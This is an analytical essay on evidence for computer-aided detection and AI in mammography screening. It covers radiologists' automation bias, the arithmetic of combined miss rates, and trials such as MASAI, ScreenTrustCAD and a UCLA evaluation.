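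The British design could be adapted for a trial of manageable size. Two radiologists would independently read each mammogram, one with CAD and one without, and the clinic would follow up any woman whom either of them recalled. Each radiologist would read half their mammograms with CAD and half without, in random order, to balance out differences in skill. The radiologist using CAD would make a final decision after seeing the marks, and the researchers would count any findings the radiologist dropped as well as any the marks added. The software would show no marks in a random share of cases, to discourage hurried first readings.

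Nishikawa would expect a reader using CAD to find about 9% more cancers every year, even after the backlog had gone. Taylor and Potts's result implies little or no difference. In the British trial, the two readers disagreed on at most about a quarter of the cancers. If they disagreed that often in a new trial, detecting an 8% difference would take some 300 cancers, or about 60,000 women at five cancers per 1,000, which is twice the size of the British trial. Detecting a true gain of 5% would take about 160,000 women.

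In a paired trial, women benefit from whichever reader finds the cancer. The trial can therefore show that CAD finds additional cancers, but not whether finding them earlier leads to smaller tumours or fewer interval cancers later. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign women to screening with or without CAD for several rounds, then read everyone's last round in the same way so that both groups' remaining cancers came to light. They would compare the total number of large or late-stage cancers, and the total DCIS, in each group. If CAD cut cancers beyond stage 1 by 10%, the trial would need more than a million mammograms in each group to show it, which is about the size of Fenton's largest observational study.

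## Whether radiologists corrected the software's errors

The second-reader protocol assumes that radiologists will catch CAD's mistakes. The software marks harmless spots and leaves some cancers unmarked, and a radiologist can also dismiss a correct mark. Researchers have tested how readers respond in each case, mostly using old mammograms with known outcomes. Readers dismissed false marks fairly well, but they also dismissed many correct ones, and in several experiments they found fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked.

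### False marks

Lehman and colleagues estimated that even on the most optimistic view, in which CAD helped find one more cancer per 1,000 women, it would leave 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms, or two to four on each. A radiologist who read 50 mammograms a day would dismiss 100 to 200 false marks daily and see a mark that revealed an overlooked cancer about once in 20 working days.

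That range fits the early film products. Diagnostic Imaging's report on Fenton's first study gave a similar number, about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer the software marks. This is too high, because the software also marks most of the cancers radiologists find by themselves. With two false marks per woman and four or five marked cancers per 1,000 women, there are about 450 false marks for each marked cancer. The figure of 2,000 makes sense only for cancers the radiologist would otherwise have missed.

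Readers rejected nearly all the false marks. In the British sample that Gilbert and colleagues studied, readers recalled 40 of the 555 healthy women whose mammograms had at least one mark (7%) and five of the 306 whose mammograms had none (2%). The marks did not necessarily cause the difference, because the software tends to mark spots that also look odd to people.

An experiment by Paul Taylor's team gives a fairer comparison, because the same people read the same films twice, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without, at least a week apart. The 50 British readers, 30 of them radiologists, judged 180 mammograms, 60 of which came from women with cancer. The software had no significant effect on their sensitivity or specificity.

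Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms from that experiment, on which readers had drawn and rated every spot they noticed. They analysed 45 of the cancer cases, leaving out those that every reader had recalled both times. When readers could see a false mark, they were 12 percentage points more likely to note the spot and 5 points more likely to rate it suspicious. Correct marks raised both likelihoods by about 3 points. False marks therefore influenced readers more than correct ones did, although readers did not rate most of the extra spots they noted as suspicious.

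The forms also showed that about 13.5% of the recalls in these cases were for a spot other than the cancer, which the reader had not identified as suspicious. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without, so the marks did not make it more common. A study that counts only recalled women will record these cancers as found, even though the readers overlooked them.

The greater harm from false marks may be that radiologists come to trust the correct ones less. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reviews research on how people use automated warnings in aviation and other fields. Some people ignore the warnings (disuse), and others rely on them over their own judgement (misuse). Trust tends to drop sharply once people notice an aid making errors. A radiologist who has correctly dismissed 2,000 marks in a row has little reason to expect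 the next one to be correct.

### Correct marks that readers ignored

Robert Nishikawa, the physicist who defended CAD against the large clinical studies, also measured how often radiologists used its correct marks. In 2012 his team asked eight radiologists to read 300 examinations, including 66 from women whose cancers the original radiologist had missed. The eight radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks. These cancers were harder to find than average, since someone had already missed them, but they are the ones a second reader is useful for.

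Two earlier studies also suggest that radiologists passed over many of the software's correct marks. Gilbert and colleagues reported that readers recalled 97 of the 119 women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, or 82%. The original readers had found 80 of those 119 cancers without any help. If the new readers recalled all 80, they recalled only 17 of the other 39 and passed over 56% of the correct marks on them. In the Florence study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 52% of the interval cancers, and the radiologists had identified 32% unaided. Even if the software marked every cancer they had identified, it also marked another 19% that they had missed. Their sensitivity rose by ten points, so on balance they used at most about half of those additional marks.

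Radiologists may dismiss a correct mark because they distrust the software, or because they look at the marked spot and judge it harmless. The FDA estimates that half of missed cancers look benign. Marks don't help with these because they show only where to look, not what is wrong there.

More informative marks might help. The version that Gilbert's team used drew a larger mark where it rated cancer as more likely. Readers recalled 49 of 52 women whose cancerous mass had a large mark and 17 of 24 whose mass had a small one. Calcifications showed no such pattern. The large marks may have been on more obvious masses, so the comparison does not prove that readers trusted large marks more. However, in a small experiment by Taylor's team, readers tended not to overrule the marks that the software circled as most likely to be cancer.

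### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against one's own judgement or other evidence. Psychologists studying it in pilots distinguished errors of commission, acting on a false warning, from errors of omission, failing to act because no warning came. In mammography, a radiologist makes an error of omission by not recalling a woman with cancer because the software left the cancer unmarked.

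Lehman and colleagues cite a large 2006 reader study, led by Stephen Taplin, which found that radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible cancer abnormal if the software had not marked it. The finding applied to lesions without calcifications, which the software also misses most often.

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 mammograms from the manufacturer's collection, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers on which ImageChecker had failed. Twenty readers who had taken part in Taylor's experiment judged the set with the software's marks. Their sensitivity was so low that the team gave the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers.

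| | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, of 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Recalled, of 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Recalled, of 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Recalled, of all 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Cleared, of 12 normal mammograms with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Cleared, of 18 normal mammograms with no marks | 94% | 88% |

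The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so part of the gap may come from the readers themselves. The team could not assign them at random, and 12 of the 20 with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. If the CAD group was generally less inclined to recall women, by the nine points seen for correctly marked cancers, that would explain only about a third of the 25-point gap for cancers with no marks. When the team excluded six cancers that experienced readers judged probably invisible, that gap shrank to 21 points but remained highly significant.

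Readers also had no warning that the software would miss two-thirds of the cancers, up from about 30% in Taylor's experiment. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

Taylor's data do not rely on comparing different readers. In the 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues identified 82 signs of cancer in the 45 cases. The software had correctly marked 48 of these signs, and the marks made readers 2.0 points more likely to rate them suspicious. Readers were 3.7 points less likely to rate the other 34 signs suspicious when using CAD. The average effect, weighted by number of signs, was a loss of 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The original experiment had found no average effect, and this analysis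 suggests that a small benefit and a small harm had cancelled out. The team concluded that "mammogram readers do not ignore prompts".

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues then asked which readers CAD helped and which it hindered, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's skill as the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalled, minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalled 75% of the women with cancer and 15% of the healthy ones would score 0.60, close to the average of 0.57.

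With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. The six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

Those 13 decisions are weak evidence. The team drew the line between the two groups after seeing the results, and Taylor's team had found no sign that able and less able readers responded differently. Readers picked for an excellent unaided score will also tend to score lower the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely to matter much. The 2008 analysis had handled this problem better by measuring skill over both readings, and it also found signs of harm among the top 10% to 20% of readers. R2 had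 compared its device to a spellchecker, and a study of spelling and grammar checkers described in the handbook chapter likewise found that skilled writers were harmed more than weaker ones when the checker missed an error.

A missing mark could lead to a missed cancer in two ways. A reader may search an image less thoroughly because the software has already searched it. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* reports that volunteers in a visual-search experiment by Trafton Drew's team explored images less completely when they had CAD, and tended to miss targets it had not marked. A reader may also see the cancer, hesitate, and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. The reader is then using CAD to judge spots as well as to find them.

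This use of missing marks has some basis. Among Gilbert's British women, 36% of the healthy ones had no marks, compared with at most 6% of those whose cancers the original readers had found. An unmarked mammogram was therefore at least six times as likely in a healthy woman as in a woman with one of these cancers, while a marked one was only about one and a half times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a healthy woman. The absence of marks is thus more informative than their presence, as Alberdi's team had suggested, but only for cancers that radiologists can find anyway. Among the women whose cancers were found later, at least 45% had no marks, a higher share than among healthy women. Many of those cancers were probably not yet visible, but an unmarked mammogram was not evidence against them.

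Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, found that the software hardly influenced radiologists in either direction. Fourteen radiologists read 300 digital mammograms with and without iCAD's software, and 15 read a different 300 with and without ImageChecker. Half of the mammograms in each set showed cancer. For both products, the area under the ROC curve was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it, and neither difference was significant. Radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the software's marks.

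Cole's result makes it less likely that missing marks do great harm on an ordinary mix of cancers, most of which the software marks, but it does not rule out small opposing effects like those in Taylor's data. The result is also poor for CAD, because an area under the curve of 0.71 left much room for the marks to help.

### Why the two miss rates cannot be multiplied

An invented example shows how much radiologists' responses to the software matter. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and a radiologist reading alone finds 80 of the cancers. The software marks 72 of those 80 and 16 of the 20 the radiologist misses.

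| How the radiologist uses the marks | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Reads without them | 80 |
| Acts on every correct mark | 96 |
| Ignores 71% of the correct marks on overlooked cancers | 85 |
| Also drops five unmarked cancers that the unaided reading would have caught | 80 |

In the third row, the radiologist acts on 29% of the 16 useful marks and detects between four and five more cancers, but misses five others. The clinic therefore detects about as many cancers as before, with the added cost and false alarms of CAD.

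One consultant said some radiologists treated the software as the first reader and examined only the marked places. In the example, a radiologist who did this would miss the eight unmarked cancers among the original 80. They would find only 88 cancers even if they recognised every marked one. If they ignored 71% of the marks on the harder cancers, they would find about 77, fewer than by reading alone.

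In the example, the radiologist misses 20 cancers in 100 and the software misses 12. The software misses 4 of the 20 that the radiologist misses, so a radiologist who acted on every correct mark would find 96. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only 2.4 cancers in 100 that both miss, and so overestimates the number found at between 97 and 98. Multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the software is as good on the cancers that the radiologist misses as on all the others. Here it misses 20% of the cancers that the radiologist misses, compared with 12% of all cancers.

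The errors are unlikely to be independent, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect. For example, 80 of the cancers might be easy and 20 hard, with the overall miss rates unchanged.

| | Radiologist misses | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy cancers | 5% (4) | 2.5% (2) | 0.1 |
| 20 hard cancers | 80% (16) | 50% (10) | 8 |
| All 100 | 20% (20) | 12% (12) | 8.1 |

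Within each row the errors are independent, so we can multiply the miss rates. In the row with 20 cancers, the radiologist and the software both miss 80% of 50% of them, or 8. Across all 100 cancers, both miss 8.1, more than three times the 2.4 we would get by multiplying the overall rates. A radiologist who used every mark perfectly would therefore find about 92. In general, the share both miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the two tend to fail on the same cancers. Here the product is 0.024 and the covariance is 0.057.

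Real data show the same overlap. The software marked 94% of the cancers that Gilbert's original readers had found, three of the seven that appeared within a year of a negative screen, and 13 of the 42 that appeared in the following two years. Some of these interval cancers were invisible on the earlier films, which exaggerates the contrast. Povyakalo and colleagues also report signs that the software's and readers' errors were correlated in Taylor's experiment.

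The marks also change how the radiologist reads, so the 20% miss rate from unaided reading may no longer apply, even if the software's errors are independent of an unaided reader's. For both reasons, the 90% sensitivity that manufacturers measured on known cancers is a poor guide to what a radiologist would achieve with CAD. The handbook chapter draws on a 1985 study of monitoring tasks to make the same point, that improving the machine in isolation does not always improve the combined results of person and machine.

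### Tests with current AI

Some newer mammography AI products give a rating or a recommended category as well as a mark, so they can mislead a reader in more ways. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist in Cologne, led the best-known early test of such advice, published in 2023 and described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The screen showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

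Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for almost 80% of the mammograms when the advice was right and for fewer than 20% when it was wrong. Among radiologists who averaged more than 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Long experience therefore did not protect radiologists from wrong advice. The gaps do not measure how much harm the wrong advice did, because the right advice may itself have helped.

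AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar test by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%). With heatmaps, they did so in 32 of 180 (18%).

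One category is a small shift, and some radiologists might have chosen the altered category without any advice, so 36% probably overstates the AI's influence. The study may also overstate how much the heatmaps helped, because radiologists saw them last, on their third reading of the same mammograms. The team had altered the rating but presumably not the heatmap, so a radiologist could notice that the two disagreed. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap is likely to match the mistake.

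The closest test of the old question about missing marks is an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with marks from a commercial Lunit product, while cameras recorded where they looked. The team had chosen the set so that the AI missed 14 cancers, correctly marked 26, wrongly marked 14 normal mammograms and left six normal ones unmarked.

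For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. If detection of the eight unmarked cancers in the invented example fell by the same proportion, the radiologist would miss three or four of them, which would cancel most of the gain from the marks.

The result is large, but several features of the study weaken it. It had only ten readers and 14 relevant cancers. More than a third of the cancers in the set were ones the AI had missed, so the study shows what may happen when AI misses a cancer, not how often that happens. Every reader also did the unaided round first. In the second round, they recalled fewer healthy women too, and specificity rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. Readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone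 the second time. If so, they should also have recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, but the abstract reports only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) lists other limits that the team acknowledged, including the use of a single company's product and readers who had little experience with AI. Inexperienced readers could make more errors, or fewer if people rely more on the software as they get used to it.

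In the eye-tracking results, readers using AI made 0.44 fixations a second on the cancers it had missed, compared with 0.47 without it. A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one place. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds when there were no marks. Over that time the difference is less than one fixation, which seems unlikely to have halved the number of cancers found. Readers may have looked in different places, or they may have seen the cancers and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them.

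The study recommended that manufacturers reduce the number of missed cancers without adding marks, since reading time rose to 34 seconds when a mammogram had four or more. This requires better software, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds false marks. The large trials will need to test whether AI also misleads readers in real screening programmes, where cancers are rare.

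### Warnings, training and recording a first opinion

The usual proposal for preventing automation bias is the second-reader protocol, in which readers examine the films first and look at the software's marks afterwards. Telling readers to do this does not seem to be enough. Those in Taylor's experiment and the 2004 study were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but they did not have to write down a decision first, and the marks were on the same printed sheet that they filled in.

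Requiring a recorded decision before showing the software's marks may work better. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes laboratory experiments in which participants searched mammograms in which cancer was rare. In one condition, the marks appeared with the image. In another, participants first gave an answer without the marks, then saw them and could change it. The second group missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But they missed 11% of the cancers that the software had correctly marked, compared with 6% in the group that saw the marks at once. People who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it, which would make them less likely to follow the software both when it is wrong and when it is right.

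In the Milan study, giving an opinion before seeing the AI's rating made almost no difference. Radiologists who had done so still switched to the AI's wrong rating in 61 of 180 cases (34%), compared with 36% when they saw the rating first. The two experiments tested different risks. Searching an image before seeing any marks ensures that the radiologist searches it, but it offers less protection when a radiologist has found a spot, is unsure about it, and then learns that the AI rated it less suspicious. The rule that a missing mark must never cancel a recall covers that case if radiologists follow it. A clinic could enforce the rule by saving each first reading and requiring a second person to approve any later decision to drop a recall.

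Warning radiologists that CAD can be wrong may reduce their over-reliance on it, depending on the wording. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a first message telling participants that CAD could be wrong had no effect on their over-reliance, but a stronger message reduced it, including when cancers were rarer. The experiments did not test whether the effect would last over the thousands of mammograms a radiologist reads. A standard caution in a manual, such as Hologic's, is probably the weaker kind of warning.

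Telling radiologists the software's error rates has a similar limit. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists took the false alarm rate into account when the software called a mammogram positive but not when it called one negative. Ignoring it after a negative result is a small mistake, because it has little effect on the chance that the woman has cancer. Suppose that five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 10% of cancers. If its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer falls from 4.3% to 0.9%, while the chance for a woman with a negative result rises only from 0.06% to 0.10%. After a negative result, the miss rate is what matters, particularly for cancers that the radiologist also finds difficult. Manufacturers seldom measure the miss rate for those cancers.

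Training probably helps readers dismiss false marks, as Gilbert's readers mostly did after two months of practice. They also recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancers the software had not marked correctly, which the team took as a sign that missing marks had not misled them. But no one in the study read those films without CAD, so it cannot show whether the same readers would have recalled more without it. Explaining the software's errors can have the opposite of the intended effect. In an experiment cited in the handbook chapter, people who knew why an aid made mistakes trusted it more and were more likely to follow its advice.

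In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, which Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser noted that radiologists used to a good AI system might not notice if its performance changed after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She advised each hospital to test its system regularly on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients. Such a test would reveal a decline in the software's performance, but not whether radiologists had begun to rely on it. To test for that, a hospital would also have to include cancers that the software misses and check whether its radiologists still recall them.

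## Whether newer mammography AI repeats the pattern

One reading of CAD's history is that the software detected cancer poorly and was used for the wrong task. Newer systems detect cancer better, and screening programmes have begun to use them for other tasks, such as deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram. The best evidence for this view is a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with the same false alarm rate. American clinics screen differently, so it is doubtful how much of the result applies to them.

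### A more accurate detector

On prepared sets of mammograms that contain many cancers, AI working alone does at least as well as a typical radiologist. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine such sets, although the system could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. When radiologists read with the same system's help, their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. But the society notes that AI only roughly matched radiologists when researchers compared it with the original readings of mammograms from consecutive screened women.

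*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a study of this second kind, covers 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, where two radiologists had read each mammogram. The researchers ran an AI system on the old images and compared it with the first radiologist. They set the AI's threshold so that it cleared the same share of healthy women as that radiologist.

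| | First radiologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of about 1,476 cancers found at screening | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Flagged, of about 557 interval cancers | 39 | 117 |
| Flagged, of all 2,033 cancers | 63.5% | 62.6% |

The AI flagged about as many cancers as the radiologist, and three times as many of the interval cancers. The comparison probably understates the AI's ability, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if the radiologists found it at the time. If the AI alone flagged a cancer that was discovered more than two years later, the study counted the flag as a false alarm.

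The older software was much less selective than the Danish system. At its strictest setting, ImageChecker 9.1 marked 88% of diagnosed cancers but also about half of all normal mammograms. The Danish system flagged 78% of the cancers found at screening while flagging only about 3% of all the women. It also caught cancers that the radiologists had missed.

Later versions may not keep improving on those missed cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara, the product used in MASAI, on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the highest score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one, while the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%. So the software got better at finding the cancers that radiologists already find. There may be little room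 to improve on interval cancers, since many of them don't show on the earlier mammogram at all.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the main result in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as Swedish programmes normally do.

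1. Transpara, made by the company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The AI also supported the radiologists in finding suspicious areas as they read, which is close to CAD's old job.

Radiologists in the AI group did about 44% fewer readings. The reduction would have been 50% if every mammogram had gone to one radiologist, so 44% implies that about one in nine went to two.

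A score of 10 gave radiologists a far better reason to look hard at a mammogram than an old CAD mark did. If 87% of the Swedish screen-detected cancers scored 10, as in Norway with the same version of the software, then about one in 20 of the mammograms that went to two radiologists showed a cancer they could find, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. Radiologists using CAD had to dismiss thousands of false marks for each mark that revealed an overlooked cancer.

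### What the trial found

The MASAI team published its results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinicians' reasoning, describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference just missed statistical significance. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of the women screened with AI and 2.0% of the others. The detection rates for the whole trial come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the other figures in the table come from Gommers and colleagues.

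| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |

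The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, because a programme that drops a second reader might miss more cancers. The team decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

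Some reports, including ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, went further and presented the 12% difference as an established reduction. The smaller numbers of large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues reported them only descriptively, and chance could easily produce differences of 10 or 16 cases between two groups of this size.

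The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, and most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group's sensitivity of 80.5% is its rate of screen-detected cancers divided by its combined rate of screen-detected and interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). If its interval cancer rate had been as high as the other group's, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The AI group had about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group about 6.8, a difference of about 60 women. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers, and chance would not usually produce a gap this large. Some women in the comparison group presumably still had undiagnosed cancers when the count stopped, and some of the extra cancers in the AI group may never have caused harm. The AI's benefit is larger than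 the sensitivity figures suggest if the gap is mostly undiagnosed cancers, and smaller if it is mostly harmless ones.

The cancer prevention panel takes the more hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is the clearest difference from CAD, where the extra cancers were mainly DCIS. Some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm, so the finding doesn't prove a benefit, but it makes one more likely.

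Nishikawa argued that when CAD improves detection, it finds a backlog of cancers missed earlier, and the detection rate then returns to its old level. The same argument applies to MASAI. The trial measured the first round with AI, when the rise should be largest, so programmes that adopt AI should expect part of the 29% rise in detection to disappear later. However, CAD produced no such rise in its first round at the clinics in Fenton's first study, even though it was compared with a single radiologist, not with two as in MASAI.

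### Which change deserves the credit

MASAI changed both the detector and its role in screening. In the AI group, the software scored every mammogram, assigned it to one or two radiologists and helped them read it. The trial shows that this combination worked at least as well as reading by two radiologists, but not how much of the gain came from the assignment or from the support during reading, or whether a weaker detector would have done as well in the same role.

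The two changes are also hard to separate in principle, because the new job needs an accurate detector. A clinic could have sent every mammogram with an ImageChecker mark to two radiologists and the rest to only one. At the software's strictest setting, about half of the normal mammograms would still have gone to two radiologists, and one in eight diagnosed cancers would have had no mark and gone to only one radiologist.

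ScreenTrustCAD, another study of AI in a programme with double reading, tested the detector without changing how radiologists read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score passed a set level, the mammogram went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had noticed anything. Reading by all three was better than conventional reading. The gain can't have come from radiologists using the AI to search, because they didn't see its output until they had finished.

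Recalls started by the AI were also more likely to find cancer than recalls started by one radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that their positive predictive value was 85% higher. The report covers nearly 55,000 women, of whom 5,489 went to a consensus discussion and 1,348 were then recalled. The discussion may account for part of the difference, because radiologists may agree to a recall for a spot that neither reader noticed only when it looks convincing.

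Studies of ordinary practice mostly agree with the trial on detection. The cancer prevention panel cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that, in one programme, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 with AI, and recalls from 5.4% to 6.1%. A rise of more than half is too large to accept without caution from a non-randomised comparison, and the AI group had only 108 cancers. Unmeasured differences could have distorted these studies, as they could have distorted the CAD studies. However, these studies found a substantial rise in detection, while the CAD studies with the same design found almost none.

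MASAI also bears on automation bias. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 81% to 75%. In MASAI, the single radiologist who read a mammogram with a low score could have relaxed in the same way. Some probably did, but any cancers they missed as a result were fewer than the cancers that AI helped to find. The trial can't show how many they missed this way, because nobody read the same mammograms without the score.

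### Two radiologists or one

MASAI reduced work by replacing two readings with one, but most American mammograms already get only one. An American clinic that copied the Swedish workflow would have to add a second radiologist to read the highest-scoring mammograms, which would increase its work by about a ninth. Without that second reading, the clinic would use the AI only to support the radiologist during reading, as CAD was used, but with a better detector.

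The other way to save work is to have no radiologist read some of the mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 past examinations. The researchers estimated that using AI to choose which mammograms radiologists read could cut readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice saves only 50%, so a 70% cut would leave some mammograms with no human reader, which MASAI did not test.

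American radiologists also recall many more women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, American recall rates approach 10% to 12% per screening round, while organised European programmes generally aim for about 3% to 7%. MASAI's radiologists recalled about 2%. As with CAD, radiologists with American recall rates probably already recall women for many of the borderline spots. The AI would then have fewer missed cancers to find, and acting on its extra flags might bring more healthy women back for tests.

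On the other hand, a radiologist working alone has more to gain from AI than a pair does. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in the Danish programme the first radiologist alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and the two radiologists together had 73.9%, with no loss of specificity. If AI can supply most of what the second radiologist adds, an American clinic could gain more than a Swedish one. That hope is reasonable, but the same reasoning failed with the old CAD. In Gilbert's 2008 trial, one reader with CAD did as well as two readers, yet American clinics got no measurable gain from it.

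UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms, but clinical benefit* lists two further differences. Swedish women wait longer between screens than most American women, which gives a missed cancer more time to grow and makes each miss more harmful. MASAI also used ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while many American clinics use tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays and reduces the overlap of normal tissue.

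### The American evidence

A large American test of current AI produced much less favorable results than the European studies. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran Transpara on 26,693 ordinary digital mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations taken between 2010 and 2019. The software rated each one as low, intermediate or elevated risk. The researchers compared these ratings with the radiologists' original decisions and used a state cancer registry to find out who developed cancer within a year. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives these results for the digital mammograms.

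| | Radiologists | AI, elevated risk counts as positive | AI, intermediate risk also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

At the elevated level, the AI would have recalled twice as many women as the radiologists and found fewer of the cancers. At the intermediate level, it would have found more cancers by recalling more than 40% of women. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives at the elevated level and 7,365 at the intermediate level.

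The intermediate category is particularly unhelpful. It held 27.8% of the mammograms but only 19.6% of the cancers, so a woman in it was less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened. The published figures imply that about 30 of roughly 150 cancers were in this group. A clinic that recalled everyone in it would have called back roughly 250 healthy women for each of those cancers. A radiologist who knew this might reasonably find an intermediate result mildly reassuring, but the name sounds like a warning. The UCLA team warned that automation bias could lead to many unnecessary recalls even if radiologists acted on only some intermediate results.

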